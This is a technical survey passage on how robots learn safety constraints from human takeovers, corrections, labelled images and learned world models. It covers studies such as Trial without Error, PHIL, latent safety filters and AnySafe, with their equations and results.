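In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), programs learned to play Atari video games while a person judged each action before the program carried it out. The researchers slowed the games down so that the person could keep up. Whenever a program proposed an action that would cause a "catastrophe", the person substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty. After four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then supervised the rest of the training at full speed.

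A blocked action is more precise evidence about the constraint than a takeover, because it shows which action the person objected to. Someone who takes over may be objecting to the robot's last action, its current position or what they expect it to do next.

In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it meant shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, while unsupervised programs caused more than 10,000 in each. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, supervision reduced the rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame. The remaining deaths occurred partly because the learning program found situations that the Blocker misjudged.

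Saunders and colleagues also tested penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them. The programs never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they occasionally had to cause another one to relearn how bad it was. A constraint learned from people may therefore need a separate program to enforce it.

All the catastrophes in these tests could be avoided at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues contrast them with losing a point in Pong, where the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost. A car close to a wall at high speed poses this harder problem, because the person must object before anything looks wrong. The method also takes a lot of human time, and the researchers estimated that some other Atari games would need years of supervision.

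### Imitating takeovers and explaining them

Having a robot announce every action before taking it is difficult and slow, so most later methods use takeovers. One of them, HG-DAgger, adds the person's actions to the training data and retrains the robot's program to imitate them. This can teach the robot how to recover, but it doesn't use the periods when the person chose not to intervene.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use those periods as well. They assume that a person intervenes when their own action would be considerably better than what they expect the robot to do:

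P(takeover) = Φ(W_H − W_R − E).

W_H is the value of the person's action, W_R is the value of the action they expect from the robot, and E is the effort of taking over. The standard normal cumulative distribution function, Φ, converts W_H − W_R − E into the probability that the person intervenes. If W_H is 3 units higher than W_R and E is 2, the probability is Φ(1), or 84 per cent. If E is 4, it drops to 16 per cent. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. A person is more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the robot's mistake would do more damage.

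Under this model, a period without a takeover suggests that the robot's behaviour was acceptable, but the evidence is weak if intervening takes a lot of effort. The program trains two neural networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for what the person expects the robot to do. After four rounds of training, with three attempts in each, a real robot arm fitted an eight-sided block through a matching hole 80 per cent of the time. In a separate study with ten people, the model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained only on earlier interventions.

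Korkmaz and Bıyık name two weaknesses that matter for inferring a constraint. Their model considers only the present state, so it doesn't represent someone who deliberately waits to see whether the robot will recover. It also assumes that people predict the robot's behaviour accurately. A further difficulty is that W measures how well the task is going. A takeover because the robot has stalled and one because it is about to hurt someone both count as a large difference in value, so the model can fit both without learning which one involved a safety limit.

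RLIF, a method that *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes, assumes less about the person's corrective actions, which don't need to be close to optimal. It gives the robot a negative reward when a takeover begins, so the robot learns to avoid situations in which people intervene. But the robot then learns the supervisor's takeover boundary as its limit, including any caution or distrust. With the supervisor who takes over 25 metres from every wall, the robot would learn to stay 25 metres away even at walking pace.

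### Takeovers of mixed quality

Taking over a humanoid robot is much harder than taking hold of a steering wheel. In the *ROVE* (2026) experiments, one person watched the robot and paused it when a failure seemed likely. A second person, wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment, then matched their posture to the robot's and took control. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the robot's hands back before making progress.

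The robot had to erase marks from a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. When the researchers trained it to imitate every takeover, as in HG-DAgger, it also learned the operators' hesitation and did worse on both tasks than a robot trained only on the original demonstrations.

ROVE instead divides each run into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. It trains a network to estimate how well the task is going from each state. Each time step subtracts 1 point, and a failed attempt subtracts 500. The end of the operator's adjustment also subtracts 500, so everything before it scores poorly. The training gives more weight to the better outcomes seen from similar states, so a clumsy recovery doesn't give a recoverable state too low an estimate. The robot then learns to favour actions that improved the estimate.

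Over three rounds of data collection and training, the success rate rose from 45.0 to 80.0 per cent with the whiteboard (20 trials per policy) and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent with the toaster (30 trials per policy).

The researchers also varied where they placed the penalty. In a version of the whiteboard test that looked 50 steps ahead, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success from 65 to 50 per cent, a difference of only three trials. The result is consistent with the idea that the start of a takeover is a poor dividing line between bad and good behaviour, but it isn't a direct test of RLIF because ROVE's training is different. ROVE also measures completed tasks, so a slow but harmless attempt can count as a failure.

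### Previewing the robot's motion

A supervisor could judge more accurately what the robot is about to do if they could see its predicted path. An earlier method, PPL, displays this path in simulated driving and manipulation tasks. If the supervisor intervenes, PPL applies their preference to the predicted future states as well as the current one.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a real robot arm with a system called PHIL. The operator wears a headset that shows the gripper's planned motion for the next 1.5 seconds, drawn in the room and updated every half second. If the plan looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot carries it out. The robot keeps planning during the takeover, and the operator returns control when the displayed plan looks acceptable.

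For most of these rejected plans, the system also has a record of what the robot actually did over the same 1.5 seconds from the same starting state. It trains the robot to prefer the second motion to the first. If ℓ is the training error the robot's policy assigns to a motion, the extra training term is

−log σ(β·(ℓ(rejected) − ℓ(executed))),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the comparison counts. The term shrinks as the executed motion becomes a better match for the policy than the rejected one.

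Each pair records what the robot was about to do, but not what would have happened if the operator had not intervened. The robot might have corrected its course at the next update, or the operator may have rejected the plan only because it was clumsy.

Jiang and colleagues compared PHIL with HG-DAgger, in which operators took over without a preview. The comparison covered four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer, with five correction episodes per condition. With one type of robot policy, the mean success rate was 70.3 per cent with PHIL and 44.0 per cent with HG-DAgger. With another type, a large pretrained model, the rates were 76.9 and 57.8 per cent. These figures measure task success, not safety violations, so they don't show that the previews prevented accidents.

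The comparison also changed two things at once, the preview and the training method. Jiang and colleagues separated them in further tests with the first type of policy and the fewest demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent, each from 25 trials:

| Task | Imitation, no preview | Imitation, preview | Preferences, no preview | Preferences, preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56 | 56 | 48 | 56 |
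| Fold a towel | 48 | 40 | 36 | 68 |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 24 | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20 | 36 | 16 | 40 |

The preview helped on all four tasks with preferences, but with imitation it clearly helped on only one and did slightly worse on another. Each trial accounts for 4 percentage points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

With corrections from two episodes that used the preview and three that didn't, imitation improved on every task, to an average of 52 per cent, but preference training fell sharply, to an average of 12 per cent. A system that learns from preferences may therefore be sensitive to how operators decide when to intervene, which is hard to control outside a laboratory.

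The length of the preview would matter more for a fast machine. At 10 metres per second, a 1.5-second preview covers 15 metres and the car needs 10 to stop, so the supervisor would first see a predicted collision with 5 metres to spare. At 20 metres per second, the preview covers 30 metres but the car needs 40 to stop, so the first preview to show a collision would come too late.

### Using only the direction of a correction

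Takeover-based methods usually train a policy, which leaves no separate constraint to inspect. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead infers the constraint from small corrections such as "left" or "brake", using only the direction of each correction, not its size.

Their robot uses model predictive control, which means that it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. It chooses the plan ξ that minimises

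B(ξ, θ) = J(ξ) − λ·ln g_θ(ξ).

J is the cost of the plan for the task, and g_θ is its safety margin. (Xie and colleagues write the margin with the opposite sign.) As the margin approaches zero, the second term grows without limit, so the robot keeps some distance from the constraint. The number λ sets how much. The margin has the form

g_θ = φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + … + θ_rφ_r,

where engineers choose the functions φ, and the robot has to learn the weights θ.

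The method assumes that a correction would, on average, improve the plan as judged by the person's true constraint θ*. It also assumes that the plan still satisfies that constraint when the correction comes. For a correction in direction a, these conditions are

a · ∇B(ξ, θ*) ≤ 0 and g_θ*(ξ) > 0,

where ∇B describes how B changes when the planned actions change slightly. The program discards every candidate θ that doesn't satisfy both. Doubling a doesn't affect either condition, which is why the size of the correction doesn't matter.

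The passenger who dislikes being close to walls provides a simple example with one unknown. Suppose the car must stay at least c metres away, c could be anything from 0 to 32, and the margin applies to the car's next position:

1. The robot guesses the middle of the range, 16 metres.
2. When the car is about to be 24 metres from the wall, the passenger signals "brake". By the robot's guess, its plan already balances progress and safety perfectly, so braking harder would be no improvement. If the passenger is right, c must be more than 16.
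3. The passenger is also assumed to act before the constraint is broken, so c must be less than 24. The robot's next guess is 20.
4. The passenger now finds the car too timid and signals "forward". This means that c is less than 20, and the next guess is 18.

The program treats the 24 metres as an upper bound on the limit, to allow for a passenger who acts early.

### The bound on the number of corrections

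With several unknown weights, the remaining candidates form a many-sided region instead of a range. The program guesses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. Every correction cuts the region through the current guess, and a cut through the centre always removes a substantial part. Xie and colleagues prove that, with r weights, at least 1/r of the volume disappears each time. They write the resulting limit on the number of corrections as

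K = ln(τ_r·ρ^r / Vol(Θ₀)) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up.

Vol(Θ₀) is the volume of the starting region, ρ is the radius of a ball of weights that would all satisfy the person, and τ_r is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions.

In a simulated pendulum test with two weights, the starting region was a square with sides of 8 and ρ was 0.02. The formula gives a limit of 16 corrections. Xie and colleagues report 17.28, which matches the formula only if the factor τ₂ = π is left out. With simulated corrections that always pointed the right way, the program needed an average of 11.76 corrections. A method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240.

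The limit on corrections rises quickly with the number of weights. For a region with sides of 2 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 7 corrections with two weights and 276 with ten. Engineers have to choose ρ without knowing how much variation the person would accept, so in practice ρ serves as a stopping rule.

### Detecting that no candidate fits

If the passenger wants 40 metres, no value between 0 and 32 is right. The passenger keeps signalling "brake", so the guesses rise from 16 to 24, 28, 30 and 31. Xie and colleagues prove that when the starting region doesn't contain the person's constraint, the remaining candidates eventually shrink to the region's boundary. The program therefore reports a probable mismatch if its guess is very close to the boundary when the corrections run out. In a pendulum test with too small a starting region, it stopped after seven corrections.

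The theorem describes what happens after infinitely many corrections, so the practical test can only suggest a mismatch. The true value could instead lie within the range, near its edge. The test can also miss another kind of mismatch. Suppose the passenger accepts 10 metres at low speed but wants 22 at high speed, and the program considers only fixed distances. The passenger would signal "forward" on slow approaches and "brake" on fast ones. If the two signals alternated, the guesses would settle at about 19 metres, well inside the range, and the boundary test would not detect the mismatch.

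### The user studies and the limits of the certificate

Fifteen people tested the method in two simulated games, with ten attempts at each. They used a keyboard to teach a drone to fly through a gate and a robot arm to reach through a slot. The success rate was 89.3 per cent in both games. Successful attempts took an average of 15.7 corrections with the drone and 16.5 with the arm, and an attempt failed if it needed more than 25.

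The same participants then taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it, by pushing the arm by hand. The success rate was 84.0 per cent, with an average of 6.88 corrections. The researchers sealed the pot's nozzle during the teaching and opened it once the participant was satisfied. An attempt counted as a success if more than 50 grams of water reached the sink, so the test didn't directly measure how much spilled elsewhere.

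In the drone game, the learned constraint matched only the top edge of the gate. All the targets were above the gate, so the drone was always climbing and people corrected it near the top. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if it has to reach a lower target. A guess that works for one set of targets may not describe the whole gate. The limit on corrections guarantees an acceptable guess only if people's actual corrections satisfy the assumptions.

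Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure. The proof assumes that corrections point the right way on average, but the algorithm permanently cuts some possible values after each one. If the true distance is 19 metres and a nervous passenger signals "brake" when the guess is already 20, the program rules out 19 for good. It also rules out 19 if the passenger reacts late, when the car is only 17 metres away, because it then excludes all distances of 17 metres or more. In the experiment of McPherson and colleagues, about one intervention in ten came too late to guarantee that the vehicle would avoid the obstacle. Xie and colleagues suggest making the cuts less strict or filtering out unlikely corrections, but they haven't tested either.

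The certificate also assumes that the engineers have supplied the dynamics, which the program needs to plan and to calculate what a correction would change. If the passenger brakes early because the road is icy, a program that assumes a dry road can only attribute the braking to a preference for more distance.

The certificate also does not guarantee safety during teaching. The robot may leave the region the person considers safe before it has learned enough, and the person then has to press an emergency stop. The limit on the number of corrections does not cover emergency stops.

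### Learning from runs that failed

A failed run shows what happens when nobody takes over, but not where the mistake was made. A car that crashes after driving 200 metres was safe for most of the way. In *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Prabhakar and Billard (2021) try to locate the dangerous part without asking a person to mark it. The person only rates each whole run as failed, safe, or successful but too close to danger.

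The program looks for a function h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Every state from a successful run must have a positive value. In the simulated test, every state from a failed run should satisfy

h(x) ≤ −0.5 + s,

where s is an allowance of zero or more that the program tries to keep small. If a state occurs in both kinds of run, the successful run takes priority and the program has to accept a large s. The blame therefore falls on the states that only failed runs visited.

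Suppose a car crashes into a wall after approaching at a constant 10 metres per second. If another driver was going that fast 12 metres from the wall and still stopped safely, the program can't label as unsafe the states that both drivers passed through at 12 metres or further back. If every successful driver had slowed down before coming within 30 metres, the program could label the crashed car's whole last 30 metres as unsafe. Failed runs confirm that there is a danger, but the program also needs successful runs that come close to the danger to find out where it begins.

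Prabhakar and Billard tested the method on a simulated point that had to reach a target without hitting a round obstacle. The learned unsafe region matched the obstacle, even though the failed runs stopped at its surface. It also gave low values to an open area that few successful runs had crossed. The point could change its velocity instantly, so it had no braking distance and its unsafe set was the same as its failure set. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method can find the point at which a crash becomes unavoidable. The method also requires known dynamics, and the researchers had not yet proved any safety guarantee. They planned to test it on a motorised wheelchair, which is harder to steer and would have a real collision in each failed run.

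## Can a robot learn to avoid a failure that it can only recognise from images?

A person can tell from a photograph whether sweets have spilled from a bag. Specifying which movements of a robot arm will spill them is much harder, because nobody has equations for a soft bag full of loose sweets, and the robot can't measure where each sweet is. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a *latent safety filter* for failures like this. People label the images in which the failure is visible, and a program works out the earlier point after which the robot can no longer avoid the failure.

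Labels of this kind are easier to interpret than takeovers, which also depend on the supervisor's reaction time and trust in the robot. Someone who labels a picture of spilled sweets only has to judge whether the failure has happened. The labels therefore describe the failure set, and the program has to calculate the unsafe set.

### From labelled images to a filter

The method relies on a *world model*, a learned program that predicts the results of actions from camera images and other sensor data. It works as follows:

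1. Engineers record the robot's images and actions in many runs, including successes, random movements and failures, and train a world model on the recordings. One part of the model, the encoder, compresses the current images into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z. Another part predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action u.
2. People look through the recorded images and label those that show a failure.
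3. A program trains a classifier that gives each latent state a score ℓ(z). The score should be positive for safe images and negative for failed ones, so it takes the place of the safety margin g.
4. The program learns a safety value function V(z) by trying out actions in the world model instead of on the real robot. It also learns a safety policy, which picks the action with the best predicted outcome.
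5. While the robot works, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow each proposed command. If the value of that state is above a small threshold ε, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

For the bag of sweets, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling anything, and in the other 150 it picked up the bag and spilled some sweets. The data had to include spills because the filter can prevent only outcomes that the world model can predict. Two cameras took 15 images a second, and an existing image-recognition network turned each image into 98,304 numbers.

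The classifier's training error for one image is

max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} if the label is "safe",

max{0, δ + ℓ(z)} if the label is "failed",

where δ is a positive number. The error disappears when safe images score at least δ and failed ones score −δ or less. Without δ, the classifier could reach zero error by giving every image a score of zero.

The value function satisfies the same equation as for the car and the wall, with latent states in place of distances and speeds:

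V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over u of V(z′) }.

This equation makes the warning come earlier. If an image is taken just before the first sweet leaves the bag, a person would label it "safe", and ℓ is positive. But if every action leads to an image of spilled sweets, the second term is negative, so V is negative too. The same reasoning applies to the image before that one, and so on back to the last moment when some action could still have kept the sweets in.

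A grid is out of the question with so many numbers, so the program approximates V with a neural network. It also uses a slightly different equation,

V(z) = (1 − λ)·ℓ(z) + λ·min{ ℓ(z), max over u of V(z′) },

with λ just below 1. This version has only one solution, which rules out the false solutions of the original equation, but it gives less weight to distant failures. Suppose the score is 1 until a failure and −1 afterwards, and the failure will happen in n steps whatever the robot does. Then V = 1 − 2λⁿ. With λ = 0.95, V is negative only during the last 13 steps before the failure. A threshold of ε = 0.3 would extend the warning to 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds at 15 steps a second. The researchers used 0.3 for the sweets, and they explain that engineers often choose a positive threshold to allow for numerical errors and delays.

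### Toppling blocks

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy first tested the method on a simulated car whose true unsafe set they could calculate. The filter received only the car's heading and a picture of the scene, but it misclassified just 2.4 per cent of states, mostly by labelling safe ones as unsafe. Its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, compared with 246 for a policy trained on the car's exact position.

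In a harder simulation, an arm had to pick up a green block standing between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule that kept the arm at a distance from them would have been wrong. The simulator supplied the labels, counting a red block as fallen when it leaned to within about 57 degrees of the table.

The researchers examined one recorded sequence of actions that ended with both red blocks on the table. The classifier marked only the final images, at step 28, as failed. The value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, although nobody had labelled those images as dangerous. A single sequence can't show how accurate such early warnings are in general. The researchers could check this warning by restarting the simulator at step 14 and seeing whether any sequence of actions keeps the blocks upright.

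They then compared four versions of the robot over 50 runs each. All used the same task policy, which had learned by trial and error with a penalty for knocking over red blocks. Two of them used SQRL, an earlier method that estimates the risk of a violation and intervenes when the estimate exceeds a threshold:

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
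| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced the number of runs with violations from 18 to 10, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The comparison with SQRL is more informative. SQRL came close to the latent filter's violation rate only at a threshold where the robot usually failed to finish, whereas with the latent filter the robot finished every run.

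### The open bag of sweets

On the real arm, the researchers tested the same filter with a person and with two learned task policies. The person steered the arm using a virtual-reality system and could handle the bag however they liked. When they gripped the closed end and pulled up sharply, the filter overrode them and the sweets stayed in. It slowed them down when they swung the bag from side to side, and it did not intervene when they lifted the bag by its open end. These trials show that the filter can modify a person's commands in real time, but they were qualitative and did not measure how often it prevents spills or how operators feel about it.

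To make the test repeatable, the researchers deliberately trained a weak policy on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end. The opening was sealed from the inside during these demonstrations so that nothing could fall out. With an unsealed bag, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, a reduction of 63.6 per cent. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100.

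The filter also made the spills smaller. The arm often lost about 85 per cent of the bag's contents without it, while three of the four remaining spills with it involved a single sweet and the fourth involved 24 per cent of the contents. A second policy, trained on careful demonstrations, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with a policy that was already safe.

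The filter has no formal guarantee because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Even a perfect value function would assure safety only within the world model's predictions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robot arms, describes such filters as valuable in practice but without strict guarantees. Cao and Bansal (2026) point out in *When World Models Lie* that the filter acts too late if the model's predictions are too optimistic. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) reduced failures on an egg-serving task from 44 to 13 per cent by planning for the worst plausible prediction.

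### Where the labels enter the training

In the block experiment, the researchers trained the classifier and the world model together. In the experiment with sweets, they trained the world model first and added the classifier afterwards. The order matters because an encoder trained without safety labels may discard details that distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this loss by sorting recorded transitions into groups with similar latent states and actions. Suppose a group contains 90 safe transitions and 10 dangerous ones. A filter that makes one decision per group has to refuse all 90 safe transitions to stop the 10 dangerous ones. Mootz and colleagues define the *overlap* as the share of all safe transitions that fall into groups containing both kinds. They prove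 that this is the smallest share such a filter can refuse while stopping every dangerous transition in the data.

Three designs have been compared on a visual navigation task: a classifier added to a finished world model, labels used in training the world model itself, and a separate encoder trained only on the labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. With all three filters calibrated to the same permitted rate of missed dangers, it also blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. But a separate encoder can recover only what the images contain, so it cannot replace a missing sensor.

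### Preventing the spill without stopping the task

A last-resort filter can prevent a spill by keeping the arm from lifting the bag at all. In a later experiment with open bags, reported in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that their task policy without a filter lifted the bag safely in 38 per cent of trials and spilled sweets in the rest. A last-resort filter prevented every spill, but the success rate was still 38 per cent because the arm left the bag on the table in the other 62 per cent.

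Their alternative, a latent control barrier function, looks for a smaller correction. It uses the rule that Oh and colleagues applied to racing, with values measured from the threshold ε:

Q(z, u) − ε ≥ γ·(V(z) − ε),

where Q(z, u) is the value of taking action u now and the best actions afterwards. Of the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the task policy's command. An arm that is about to pull the bag up and sideways can then continue sideways without the upward part.

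The rule doesn't work with an ordinary classifier. Suppose a classifier gives 1 to every image of a car in front of a wall and −1 to every image of a crash. If the car has strong brakes and is travelling at 10 metres per second, V is 1 at 100 metres from the wall and, ignoring the discount λ, still 1 at 10.1 metres, because full braking would prevent the crash from either distance. Every action that leaves the car able to stop gets the same value, so the filter, which is meant to be smooth, changes nothing until the last moment and then has to intervene as abruptly as a last-resort filter.

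Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove a related result about steepness. Let L_ℓ be the largest rate at which the score ℓ changes between states, and let L_f be the largest factor by which the dynamics can move two nearby states apart in one step. If λL_f is less than 1, the steepness of V is at most

L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − λ)/(1 − λL_f) }.

If the score changes gently, V therefore does too. The evidence that a steep score causes problems comes from the experiments, since the theorem doesn't show that it always does. The theorem's condition may also fail for objects such as a block balanced on its edge, where a tiny difference decides which way it falls.

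The researchers changed the training in two ways. First, they made the classifier's score change gradually. The new training error still rewards the right sign for each label, and also penalises scores that change too steeply or too slowly along straight lines between safe and failed latent states. This requires no extra labels. In a simulation with a car and two obstacles, the new training error reduced the largest change in score within one time step from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the classifier less accurate. The new score reflects distance between latent states, which has no physical unit, so an inspector can't use it to work out how many centimetres or seconds remain.

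Second, they changed the experience from which V is learned. Earlier filters learned only from the safety policy's behaviour. That policy might never grip the bag, so the program had little basis for judging the actions of a policy that does. The new program takes half its experience from the safety policy and half from the task policy. Without this change, the filter moved the arm erratically and let it spill sweets in 20 per cent of trials of a deliberately unsafe lift.

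At run time, the filter can compare about 7,600 candidate actions in 10 milliseconds, because it reads Q directly instead of predicting the result of each action with the large world model. The final comparison covered three starting positions with 20 trials each:

| Filter | Spilled | Left the bag unlifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Last-resort | 0% | 62% | 38% |
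| Barrier rule, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier rule, gradual classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The full method lifted the bag safely every time from the starting position where the task policy always spilled. It succeeded in only 40 per cent of trials from the position where the policy varied its grip, partly because the corrections sometimes pushed the arm into situations that the task policy hadn't learned to handle.

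The researchers report that, in simulation, the new filter's average correction was 45 per cent smaller than that of a last-resort filter using the same gradual classifier (1.1 compared with 2.0). With an ordinary classifier, the average correction was 1.5 for a last-resort filter and 1.3 for the barrier rule. The complete method's corrections were therefore only about a quarter smaller than those of the older method, a last-resort filter with an ordinary classifier. All four filters kept the car safe in at least 97 per cent of runs, compared with 41 per cent for the unfiltered policy.

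No person steered the robot in these experiments. The racing study suggests that operators would prefer the smaller corrections, but training the filter for a person would be harder, because it needs examples of the commands it will judge and a person has no fixed policy to copy. Recordings of people working without a filter may not be enough, since some of Broad and colleagues' participants drove much more boldly once they had one.

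### Giving the constraint as an image

These filters prevent only the failure that people labelled before training. But a robot that sweeps small objects across a table may have to keep them out of an area one day and collect them there the next. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint at run time with an image of the unwanted outcome, such as chocolates lying in the forbidden area.

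The robot encodes the picture as a latent state, z_c, and compares its current latent state, z, with z_c. A direct comparison works poorly because two images can be similar in ways unrelated to the failure. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a *projector*, a small network that converts latent states so that their similarity reflects features relevant to the failure. For the sweeping robot, they labelled 300 runs with the objects' positions and trained the projector to give images with objects in similar places a high similarity, s(z, z_c).

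The program learns the safety value function by repeatedly drawing a random image from the world model's training data and treating it as the forbidden outcome. This teaches one filter to avoid many outcomes. When the filter is later given any image, it estimates how closely the scene will come to resemble that image even if the robot does its best to prevent this, and it intervenes when the estimate reaches a threshold τ.

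The threshold determines how close is too close. Agrawal and colleagues set it with conformal prediction:

1. They collect pairs of images that count as showing the same failure by the user's standard.
2. They calculate the similarity of each pair and rank the N results from highest to lowest.
3. They choose a permitted miss rate α and set τ to the result at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up.

With 99 pairs and α = 0.1, τ is the 90th-highest similarity. For a new pair drawn in the same way as the calibration pairs, this guarantees that

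P( s(z, z_c) ≥ τ, given that both images show the same failure ) ≥ 1 − α.

The test will therefore recognise at least 90 per cent of matching failures on average. This guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, since a threshold low enough to match every pair of images would also satisfy it. The recognition rate for any one picture a user supplies may also be below 90 per cent.

The calibration covers only the similarity test, so it doesn't mean that the robot will avoid the failure in 90 per cent of runs. The filter applies the threshold to the value function, which also has to predict where the objects will go. Agrawal and colleagues prove that using the threshold this way is valid if the value function is exact. They assume that the function's errors are small in practice, because calibrating it directly would require knowing the true unsafe set.

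In a simulation with a car, the value function could be checked against the true answer for 50 constraint images. It classified 8.2 per cent of unsafe states as safe, or 48 per cent without the projector. The figure for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle was 4.1 per cent. Of the starting states from which the car could stay safe, the safety policy kept it safe in 92.4 per cent, about the same as the fixed filter's 90.8 per cent. The thresholds were then calibrated for forbidden circles with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, with a small margin added to each. The car's closest approach to the centre averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively, so the user could change the size of the forbidden area without retraining.

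On the real arm, the researchers recorded 30 runs in which a person swept objects towards a forbidden area, then replayed the same commands with the filter on. In less than 2 per cent of the measurements, the objects were closer to the pictured outcome than the threshold allowed. The researchers also tested three fixed filters, each made for a different area. When the image showed a new area between two of these, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the fixed filters did. A replay can't show how a person would respond to being overruled, and the trials with a live operator were again only qualitative.

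AnySafe has been shown to work only with pictures like those in the world model's training data. Its flexibility also depends on what the engineers chose in advance for the projector to learn. A picture of chocolates in a corner could mean "keep this corner clear", "don't pile things up" or "don't touch the chocolates". Because the projector learned about positions, the robot will always act on the first meaning.

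### Constraints in words and labels from machines

Words could remove some of this ambiguity. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter to follow instructions such as "avoid the milk box". In a simulated task of moving a block past several objects, with camera images as input, the filter reduced collisions with the named object from 76 to 46 per cent of runs. In a wiping task it reduced them only from 84 to 72 per cent. The filter did better when the instruction named the coloured block to pick up next. With three blocks, the filtered robot picked them up in the right order in 80 per cent of runs, whereas the unfiltered robot never did.

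Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether AI systems that interpret images and text could replace the people who label failures. They showed eleven such systems 500 images of a robot arm, half of which showed the robot disturbing an object it had been told to leave alone. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the most accurate, recognised 95.2 per cent of the safe images but only 56.4 per cent of the failures. Another system caught 85.6 per cent of the failures but wrongly flagged nearly two thirds of the safe images. A filter trained on labels like these would have learned that many failures are acceptable. The researchers used distances from the simulator as labels instead. The test results date from August 2026, and newer systems may do better.

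### What a label can express

Labels work best for visible events that people can agree on, such as a spill or a fallen block. They can also capture some preferences that nobody has put into numbers. The passenger who dislikes being close to walls could sort pictures of the parked car into "fine" and "too close" without naming a distance. If the acceptable distance depends on speed, the passenger would have to judge short videos instead, and the latent state would have to include speed.

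A label on a single image doesn't reflect how the situation arose, so a driver who has crept up on the car in front gets the same label as one who has just been cut off. In their task with blocks, Tabbara and colleagues avoided a similar problem by giving the filter a new instruction at each stage, which is possible when engineers know the stages in advance.

Some harms don't show up in a camera image. Another sensor can sometimes supply the training labels, but the robot may still be unable to recognise the harm. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used a thermal camera to label when wax in a heated pan became too hot. A filter that received only ordinary images, both in training and in use, failed to lift the pan off the heat in 17 of 20 trials. In another test, the spill was visible, but an opaque bottle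 hid whether there was any rice to spill. The camera-only model predicted less than a 20 per cent chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one.

Delayed harm creates a different problem. Suppose a robot drips water on a kitchen floor and someone slips on it ten minutes later, which is 9,000 steps at 15 steps a second. In the earlier example with scores of 1 and −1, λ would have to be above 0.9999 for V to be negative when the water lands, and the world model would have to predict who will walk through the kitchen. Labelling the puddle itself as a failure is more practical, but people can do this only if they already know that puddles cause falls, and the filter might then stop the robot from mopping the floor.

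Social harms are harder still, because they often depend on facts about the people involved. A robot arm holding a spoon near someone's mouth is helpful if the person has asked to be fed and frightening if they haven't. The two images can be almost identical, so a labeller who doesn't know the person has to guess. If several labellers disagree, training fits one boundary to all their answers, which may suit none of the people the robot will work with. The person can also change their mind without any visible sign. Social harms weren't labelled in any of these experiments, so it is unknown how badly a filter would do. More images of spoons and faces wouldn't show whether the person had agreed, so the robot would have to ask them, and the filter would need their answer as a separate input.

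## What happens when the learned model of the dynamics is wrong?

A safety filter relies on a model of the dynamics, whether that is a world model or an estimate of a car's brakes. A learned model can be wrong in at least four ways:

| Error | Example for the car and the wall | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded disturbance | Full braking slows the car by 3 to 5 m/s each second, depending on the load | Plan for the worst value, and narrow the range by measuring |
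| Too little data | The training runs contain no hard braking | Record the missing runs |
| Unfamiliar situation | A model trained on dry roads is used in snow | Detect that the predictions are unreliable, then retreat or stop |
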